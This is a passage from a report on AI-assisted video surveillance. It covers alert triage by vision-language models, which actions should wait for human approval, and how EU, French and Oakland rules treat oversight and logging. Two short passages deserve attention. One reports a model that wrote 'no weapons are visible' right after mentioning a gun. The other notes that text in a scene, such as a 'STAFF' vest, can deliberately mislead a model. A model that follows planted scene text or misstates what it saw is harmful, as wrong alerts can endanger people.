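The two stages can also make the same mistake because both rely on the same dark or blurry picture. The first stage can also cause the second one's error. Mokhtari and colleagues examined 40 clips, including 13 normal ones that the graph agent had wrongly flagged. In eight of those 13, the agent had followed false object detections, sometimes of weapons. Flat text avoided these errors because it placed each detection beside descriptions that made the detection implausible. A checker should therefore see the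 surrounding scene, not just the part that triggered the alert.

A model's written reason for its verdict isn't a second opinion, because the same model produced both. In an early version of the violent-video system, 91 per cent of the descriptions ended with a sentence such as "No weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries are visible", sometimes just after mentioning a gun. The model had been instructed to mention those things only if it saw them. Rewording the instruction cut the share of descriptions containing a negation to 6 per cent. A reviewer could easily have assumed that "no weapons are visible" meant the model had looked for weapons and found none, and automation bias would make the statement harder to doubt.

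Reasons are more useful if they point to evidence that a person can check. The flat-text system cited observations to support each decision. When the researchers hid those observations and ran the system again, 49 per cent of its decisions changed, compared with 0.6 per cent when they hid the same number of observations at random. The citations therefore often identified what the decision depended on. The graph agent's citations were about as faithful, but its decisions were less accurate, so a system can correctly cite the evidence it used and still make the wrong decision.

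Words in the scene can mislead the model too, because it reads text as well as recognising objects. A sign about filming might lead it to treat a real fight as staged, and a vest marked "STAFF" might make an intruder seem authorised. Some people will use such text deliberately. In systems that transcribe speech, anything said near a microphone also becomes input to the model. Cavasin and colleagues acknowledge that such models can be deliberately manipulated, but their experiments used ordinary footage. The safest rule is to let words in a scene raise an alert's priority but never to dismiss an alert because of them alone. A badge record is better evidence than a vest that someone is authorised.

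### Ranking or dismissing?

The model can put the most serious alerts at the top of the list instead of dismissing any. If it ranks a serious alert too low, staff see it later, but they can still find it on the list.

In the violent-video study, the single model scored a randomly chosen violent clip higher than a randomly chosen normal one 99.7 per cent of the time. Flat text did so 99.2 per cent of the time, and the graph agent 95.1 per cent. If flat text ranked 990 false alerts and ten real ones as accurately as it ranked the clips, an average of about eight false alerts would appear above each real one. For the graph agent, the average would be about 49. But some real events would rank much lower than average, and many scores were so close to 0 or 1 that they gave little help in ordering similar clips.

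Ranking alerts is safer than dismissing some of them only if staff sometimes reach the bottom of the list. Four reviewers who can judge 80 alerts an hour between them will see every alert when 60 arrive each hour. A checker that dismissed half would remove 30 that the reviewers had time to judge. When 150 arrive each hour, staff miss 70 if the alerts are ranked and 75 if half are dismissed, so the choice makes little difference to how many they see.

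The case for ranking alerts rather than removing them is strongest when a missed event could lead to a death, as with a gun or a person on railway tracks. These alerts are usually rare enough for staff to check them all. The model can label an alert as a possible false alarm, but it shouldn't be able to remove it.

Automatic dismissal is easier to justify for common, low-risk alerts that independent evidence explains. For example, a guard would probably learn nothing from checking an alert about a door held open for 20 seconds if a valid badge had unlocked it and the video shows one person carrying a box through. If the badge record is missing or the model returns "uncertain", the alert should stay on the list.

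The model's confidence score is a poor basis for drawing that line. Cavasin and colleagues use such scores to choose which flagged frames to show first, but warn that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. A score of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that 93 out of 100 alerts with that score are correct. To find the actual share, staff would have to check a sample of those alerts, separately for each type, and repeat the check whenever the model changed.

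## Which actions should wait for a person, and what does the law require?

The same surveillance system may be able to zoom in a camera and send armed police, so it makes sense to decide separately for each action whether it needs a person's approval. If the system wrongly flags a man at a gate, zooming in takes away some of his privacy for a few seconds, but sending armed police could lead to his death.

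### Eight actions, from recording to calling the police

Whether an action should wait for a person depends mainly on how much harm it does if the alert is wrong, whether staff can undo it, and how soon it would be too late to act.

| Action | Harm if the alert is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Time available | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a recording | Small for one clip, larger as clips pile up | Yes, by deleting it | Days | Automatic, with a deletion date |
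| Zooming in | Brief loss of privacy, and nobody sees the rest of the scene | Mostly | Seconds | Automatic |
| Following one person | A record of where they went | Partly | Seconds | Automatic for a few minutes |
| Searching past footage | Reveals days of someone's life | No | Usually hours | A person decides |
| Sounding a speaker | Fright or embarrassment | No, but the harm is small | Seconds | Automatic at closed sites |
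| Locking a door | Can trap people or shut them out | Yes, if someone notices in time | Seconds | Automatic only if people can still get out |
| Launching a drone | Films bystanders, and could crash | Partly | A minute or two | A person decides, with few exceptions |
| Calling the police | Detention, injury or death | Often not | Minutes | A person decides |

Acting without a check is worthwhile if:

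chance the alert is right × benefit of acting sooner > chance it is wrong × harm of acting wrongly

The benefit of letting a system act without a human check depends on how much the saved time matters. If the police need ten minutes to arrive, a 30-second check adds 5 per cent to the wait. But a train may reach someone on the tracks within those 30 seconds.

Suppose one in ten alerts about people on railway tracks is correct, and each false one stops a train with 400 passengers for three minutes. The nine unnecessary stops for each real person would delay passengers by 180 hours in total. Most people would accept that for a good chance of saving a life. In the earlier station example, there were 240 false gun alerts for each true one. Sending armed police automatically would make sense only if reaching one real gunman a minute or two sooner justified 240 armed responses to innocent people.

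Saving a recording is the easiest step to automate, because otherwise the recording is often lost. Security Management describes people who fake a fall and wait to file a claim until the company has deleted its footage. Software could archive every apparent fall, but it would also save clips of people who really fell, so the clips need a deletion date.

Zooming is of little use unless it is automatic, because a guard who has to approve each zoom could look at the scene instead. Following someone from camera to camera is more intrusive, and the longer the system does it, the more likely it is to have switched to the wrong person. One compromise is to let the software follow someone for five minutes and then stop unless a guard agrees to continue.

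Searching old footage is rarely urgent, but it can be when police are hunting a gunman. In slides about such a hunt in Atlanta in May 2023, Clare Garvie, of a US association of defence lawyers, describes gunshot microphones that automatically make camera footage rewind and stream to the control room. The slides also mention 1,800 emergency calls, a volume that would leave staff little time to find the right cameras by hand. Rewinding nearby cameras by two minutes reveals little about anyone's life, unlike searching a month of footage for one man, which can reveal where he works, worships and sleeps.

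A loudspeaker can drive off an intruder before a guard has opened the alert, and a mistaken warning at a locked depot does little harm. The risk comes from the further steps that a system like Verkada's is meant to take if the person doesn't comply. Someone who is deaf or doesn't understand the language would also appear to ignore the warning, so that alone shouldn't trigger a call to the police.

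Locking a door automatically could keep a gunman out of a corridor when a minute's delay would be fatal, but it could also shut pupils out with him. Even if the lock always opens from the inside, so that no one is trapped, the school still has to work out in advance who might be locked out.

Some systems could call the police automatically because the reviewer may be busy, asleep or absent during a shooting, but Kenwood and decades of false burglar alarms are reasons not to. Software can shorten the delay without removing the reviewer. While the reviewer looks at the picture, the software can open the live feed, find the nearest patrol and prepare the message, so that approval takes one press.

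The software could also act after 30 seconds unless someone refuses. If a reviewer has time for only half the alerts, the software will then act on the other half without review, whereas if it had to wait for approval, it wouldn't act on them at all. It should probably stop a train unless someone refuses, but it should send armed police only after someone approves.

### Do police drones launch themselves?

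Many police drones can fly themselves, but in most publicly described programmes, staff monitor emergency calls and decide whether to send one. Police in these "drone as first responder" programmes keep the drones at fixed sites, often on roofs. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder* describes launches by a pilot on site, a pilot at a remote desk, or a sensor such as a gunshot detector. It calls automatic dispatch the "next evolution" of these programmes.

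Vendors' descriptions conflict on whether a person decides to launch a drone. In February 2026 the drone maker Skydio wrote that its software connects to alert systems, including gunshot detectors and plate readers, to "automatically initiate" launches. By August, Skydio said the same connections give "an authorized pilot" the information needed to assess the event and respond. Flock Safety's *Best Public Safety Drones for Smarter, Safer Emergency Response* (2026) promises launches on alerts "without waiting for human intervention", but doesn't name a police force that launches drones this way.

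Accounts of particular cities are more useful. CJTTEC describes the programmes in Brookhaven and Miami Beach, and Skydio describes Omaha's. Police1's *How Dunwoody Police use drones to speed response and improve officer safety*, which Flock sponsored, covers a Flock customer. Fernández's *Called 911?* covers New York and St Louis.

| City | What prompts a flight | Who launches the drone |
|---|---|---|
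| Brookhaven, Georgia | Emergency call | A rooftop pilot, at an operator's request |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Gunshot alert | A pilot, from the alert |
| Dunwoody, Georgia | Call for service | An officer, in the case described |
| St Louis, Missouri | Emergency call or gunshot alert | Police pilots operate the drones |
| Miami Beach, Florida | An officer's request for backup, sent by body camera | Software, in a trial |
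| New York | Selected calls and gunshot alerts | Not stated, though the drones fly themselves |

The clearest example of an automatic launch is in Miami Beach, where a drone takes off after a police officer has asked for help. New York may launch drones on gunshot alerts without a person's command, but the phrase "fly autonomously" could equally mean that the drone flies itself after someone presses a button. Government Technology reports that Dallas police still plan to connect their drones to gunshot detectors and license plate readers.

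Police in a large city can't send a drone to every prompt, so a person or a rule has to choose which ones get a flight. Skydio says Los Angeles police receive more than 9,000 markers a day in its software, each showing a possible destination. If every marker led to a 15-minute flight, about 94 drones would be in the air on average.

There are good reasons to decide quickly whether to send a drone. Brookhaven's drones took 70 seconds on average to respond in 2024 and arrived before officers on 72 per cent of more than 1,700 calls. CJTTEC notes that a drone can show that a person reported to have a gun is holding a phone, so a flight may prevent a wrongful armed stop. Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities* reports that drones went to 162 emergency calls during a two-month trial in Fort Worth and cleared 11 without an officer attending.

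But drones also film people who have nothing to do with the call. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out that they can see into back gardens and through windows. It cites an analysis of drone flights in Chula Vista, California, which found that many were for low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. A pilot who takes ten seconds to decide whether to launch makes a 70-second response 14 per cent longer, which is acceptable for most calls. Automatic launch is easier to justify for gunshot alerts, if local tests show that the alerts are usually right and the camera faces the horizon until the drone arrives, as it does in Fort Worth.

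Federal air safety rules currently require a qualified person to be involved. Police need certified pilots, and they need a waiver to fly a drone out of the pilot's sight. According to EFF, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received such waivers by February 2026, although not all had started a programme. The technology lets one operator handle several drones.

A new federal rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight could relax the requirement for certified pilots. As proposed, it would require a supervisor and, where needed, flight coordinators, but not individual pilot certificates, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments*. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reports that the aviation regulator sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. How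 much the rule would change police flights depends on the final text, which was not yet public.

### What makes an approval real?

Skydio says that police in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, now have a drone in the air within 10 seconds of an emergency call. If a pilot approves the launch, the pilot can't give it much thought. That may be fine for launching a drone, but 10 seconds would be far too short to decide whether a blurry object is a gun.

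Brian Allen, a lawyer and technology adviser, told Security Management that having "a human in the loop" isn't enough, and that companies must decide where the person comes in, why there, and on what criteria. Four conditions matter most, and a control room can check each of them:

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Compare how long reviewers take with how long the video lasts |
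| Independent evidence | Ask whether they saw anything besides the picture and label that caused the alert |
| Authority to refuse | Count refusals, and find out whether anyone got into trouble for one |
| A workload that permits judgement | Measure utilisation in the busiest hour, not over the whole day |

The number of refusals can reveal a rubber stamp even without a detailed study. Suppose sampling shows that 10 per cent of alerts are correct, but a guard approves 90 per cent of them. Out of 1,000 alerts, the guard has approved 900 when only 100 were right, so at least 800 approvals were mistakes. (A low approval rate is no proof of good judgement, since the guard could be refusing the wrong ones.)

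A guard's authority to reject an alert is harder to measure. He may lose his job if he refuses to call the police about a real gun, but if he calls them about a false alarm, he can say he followed the alert. Unless managers defend reasonable refusals that turn out badly, he has a strong incentive to approve the call.

### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) challenges the assumption behind most approval rules. His argument runs roughly as follows:

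1. A government wants to use an algorithm that people fear will make harmful mistakes.
2. It promises that a person will oversee the algorithm.
3. Most research suggests that people can't reliably catch the mistakes.
4. The promise therefore makes the algorithm acceptable without making it much safer.
5. When something goes wrong, the overseer is there to take the blame, and the vendor and the officials who chose the system escape it.

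Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification.

One reply is that human oversight sometimes works. Kenwood's safety staff recognised a bag of crisps within two minutes, and Roseville's dispatchers say they have stopped every misread plate from leading to a traffic stop. Both groups had few alerts and something independent to check them against. These cases are a reason to specify the conditions for oversight, as in the table above, rather than abandon it. But Kenwood also supports Green, because police pointed guns at students even though staff had caught the error.

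Another reply is that a weak check is better than none. If a system produces 1,000 false alerts and reviewers catch 60 per cent, 400 get through instead of 1,000. Green can answer that the city might never have bought the system without the promise of human review, and then there would have been no false alerts. The disagreement is then largely about what the city would have done without that promise. Adding reviewers clearly helps where a system is already running and will stay, but a council that is still deciding shouldn't count an untested promise of review in the system's favour.

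Liability law offers the person monitoring alerts some protection from taking all the blame. Brandon Reilly, a lawyer quoted by Security Management, expects courts to treat an AI agent's actions much like those of a person acting on a company's behalf. The article mentions a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund its chatbot had offered. But that ruling settled a dispute over money after the event, and it's much harder to compensate someone for an armed arrest.

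### When can European police use live face recognition?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, is strictest about identifying people in public. Article 5 bans police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. This means comparing faces or other bodily features with a database, at a distance and without significant delay. There are three exceptions:

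- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even in these cases, the member state must have passed a law allowing it, and the police may search only for particular people. They need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. The police can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the match.

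The emergency rule is sensible because people can die during a delay. But deletion undoes only part of the harm, since an officer may already have stopped the wrong person.

The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers police use, so it doesn't directly stop a shop from running live face recognition, although the Act's other rules and data protection law may. It probably also doesn't cover software that follows a man across a depot by his jacket, as long as nobody compares his body with a database of known people.

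### Which surveillance uses are high-risk?

The Act regulates a longer list of uses, set out in Annex III, as "high-risk". Whether a system is covered depends on its purpose, and the list leaves out much ordinary video analytics.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Identifying people at a distance by their faces, live or in recordings | High-risk where not banned |
| Inferring ethnicity or emotions from video | High-risk where not banned |
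| Profiling people during a criminal investigation | High-risk |
| Dispatching police or ranking emergency calls | High-risk |
| Monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour | High-risk |
| Checking a visitor who knowingly uses a door sensor | Generally outside the list |
| Detecting a crowd, an abandoned bag or someone crossing a line | Generally outside the list |
| Comparing licence plates with a hotlist | Generally outside the list, unless it forms part of profiling |

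SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* distinguishes identification at a distance from identification in which the person consciously takes part, such as at a door. Gun detection is harder to classify. It identifies an object, so it isn't biometric identification, but if the software also sent police to the scene by itself, the emergency dispatch entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses could apply.

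The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are meant to help with such cases. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the draft a person's involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a guard who clicks "approve", which partly answers Green's objection.

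The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act just before then to delay them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Until then, operators of listed systems have to rely mainly on data protection law and national rules.

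### Stop buttons, second opinions and logs

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 14 will require providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements match much of the research described earlier. But the ability to stop the system is little help to someone who has 40 unopened alerts and doesn't know which action to stop.

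An additional rule for remote biometric identification bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, if the check is deemed disproportionate, EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, whose mistakes are the most likely to end in an arrest or a refusal at the border.

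How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two reviewers' mistakes are. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20 per cent of 1,000 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 40 false matches get past both. If the same 200 lookalikes fool both reviewers, all 200 get through, and the second check doubles the work without catching any of them. A second reviewer who can consult different evidence, such as another photograph or the person's known whereabouts, is more useful than one who looks at the same pair of faces.

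Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell the provider and the authorities
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

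Many public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must cover how they will carry out human oversight. Police searching recordings for a particular suspect's face generally need authorisation within 48 hours, and they may not run untargeted searches.

### France limits the software, Oakland reports on it

France passed a narrower law in May 2023 to allow AI video analysis around the Paris Olympics. It and Oakland's surveillance ordinance tackle different parts of the problem:

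| | France's 2023 law | Oakland's ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI analysis of video at large events | Surveillance technology used by the city |
| Who gives permission | The state's local representative, for a limited time and place | The City Council, after advice from the Privacy Advisory Commission |
| Automatic decisions | Software may only draw attention to set types of event | Left to the policy for each technology |
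| Public scrutiny | An evaluation of the whole trial | A written report every year |
| Duration | Trial ended on 31 March 2025 | Continuing |

The French law banned face recognition and automatic links with other databases. It also required people to remain in control of the software and barred decisions about individuals based on an alert alone. It therefore ruled out the higher levels of autonomy. The trial showed that software limited to raising alerts can still produce tens of thousands of unnecessary ones.

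Parliament tried to extend the experiment in 2025, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because legislators had attached it to an unrelated transport bill. A later bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics proposed reviving the experiment until the end of 2027. The 2023 authorisation has expired, so any new use needs a newer legal basis.

Oakland's ordinance relies on disclosure. After the council approves a technology, city staff must report on it each year to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission. The commission then recommends that the council allow continued use, end it or change the policy. The 2026 report on plate readers covers how police used them, who received the data, where the cameras were, complaints, audits, security breaches, results, records requests and costs.

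Because of this duty, Oakland's police department disclosed that it had turned off alerts for stolen plates and stolen vehicles. It reported this under the heading on how it had used the technology. That heading doesn't specifically cover disabled alerts, so a less forthcoming department might have given only the totals.

The report's audit also leaves out the 1.1 million alerts, which nobody sampled to see how many were right. Police instead checked 496 randomly chosen searches of old plate readings and found that 98 per cent included a case or incident number and all gave a type of crime. These high rates are unsurprising because the software now requires officers to fill in these boxes before they search.

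The plate reader policy is stricter about what officers do after an alert. An alert by itself can justify following a car but not stopping it. Officers must record each stop that results from an alert, with their name, their reason for responding, the time and the outcome. The policy doesn't require them to record alerts they ignore. A revised version submitted to the commission adds "two-key" approval for sharing data with another agency, though a single officer can still respond to an alert.

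State law adds further duties. California's plate reader law requires operators to publish a usage policy and to log who searched the data, when and why. According to EFF, another California law, AB 481, requires police to give notice and adopt a policy before acquiring drones, and to report on their use every year. Tom's Hardware's *New semi-autonomous 911 drones will reach nearly all of Knoxville* reports that Tennessee law and police policy bar drones from random patrols, which limits when a drone can fly whether a person or a system launches it.

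### Does any rule require enough staff?

None of these rules limits how many alerts a person may have to judge or requires an operator to hire more people when alerts increase. The AI Act comes closest by requiring "necessary support" for overseers. A regulator could reasonably decide that a reviewer with twice as many alerts as she can open lacks that support, but the Act gives no figure. Oakland can comply with its ordinance by reporting that it has too few officers.

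A useful rule would require each operator to show that, in its busiest regular hour, alerts take up no more than about 80 per cent of the reviewers' time. Eight reviewers who spend three minutes on each alert could then handle up to 128 alerts an hour. If more arrived, the operator would have to add staff, remove alerts or publish which ones it doesn't answer. A fixed ratio, such as one reviewer for every 100 cameras, would be a poor alternative because 100 cameras might produce five alerts a day or 500, and better software would soon make the ratio obsolete.

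Managers could cheat by assuming that each alert takes 30 seconds, which would raise the permitted number to 768. The handling time should therefore come from tests in which reviewers judge known events correctly. Small police forces that can't afford such tests or the extra staff could use fewer alert types, which would be more honest than sending alerts when no one is there to review them.

### What should the record contain?

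Existing rules require parts of a useful record. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act will require logs of when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified it. California's law covers searches, and Oakland's policy covers stops. To reconstruct a case such as Kenwood, an investigator would need one record that runs from the first detection to the final outcome:

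| Entry | Minimum contents |
|---|---|
| System action | What the software did, when, which rule or model version caused it, and whether a person approved it |
| Camera movement | Where the camera pointed, how far it zoomed, and who or what controlled it |
| Alert | Its number, type, time, evidence and recipients, and when each recipient opened it |
| Dismissal | Who or what closed it, after how long, and why |
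| Override | Who changed or cancelled a decision, and who received the change |
| Outcome | What people found at the scene, any stop, force or arrest, and whether the alert was right |

The alert number should appear in every later entry, including the police dispatch record. The system should also record when an alert type was off or a camera wasn't working, since otherwise no one reviewing the log can tell whether a lack of alerts means that nothing happened or that the system couldn't detect it.

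At 2 kilobytes each, text records for all of Oakland's 2025 alerts would take up about 2.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so storage is not a good reason to leave them out. Staff time is a bigger obstacle. If an officer spent one minute recording the outcome of each alert, the work would take more than 18,000 hours a year. To reduce this work, software can fill in most entries automatically, and staff can record outcomes only for alerts that led to action and a random sample of the rest.

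Images are harder to justify keeping because they show people who may have done nothing wrong. Oakland deletes plate photographs after 30 days, and Knoxville plans to delete drone video after 15 unless it is evidence. If a man complains on day 40 that police stopped him because of a false alert, the images may already be gone, and the text log may show that the alert existed but not whether it was reasonable. An operator could keep images longer when an alert led to a stop, a search or the use of force, and delete the rest on schedule.

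The log can also become a surveillance tool, since it lists whom the cameras followed and where those people went. Investigators and auditors need access to individual entries, while the public needs only totals: how many alerts arrived, how many nobody opened, how many were right and how many led to the use of force. Those totals need a separate category for "not recorded", which the Los Angeles logs lacked.
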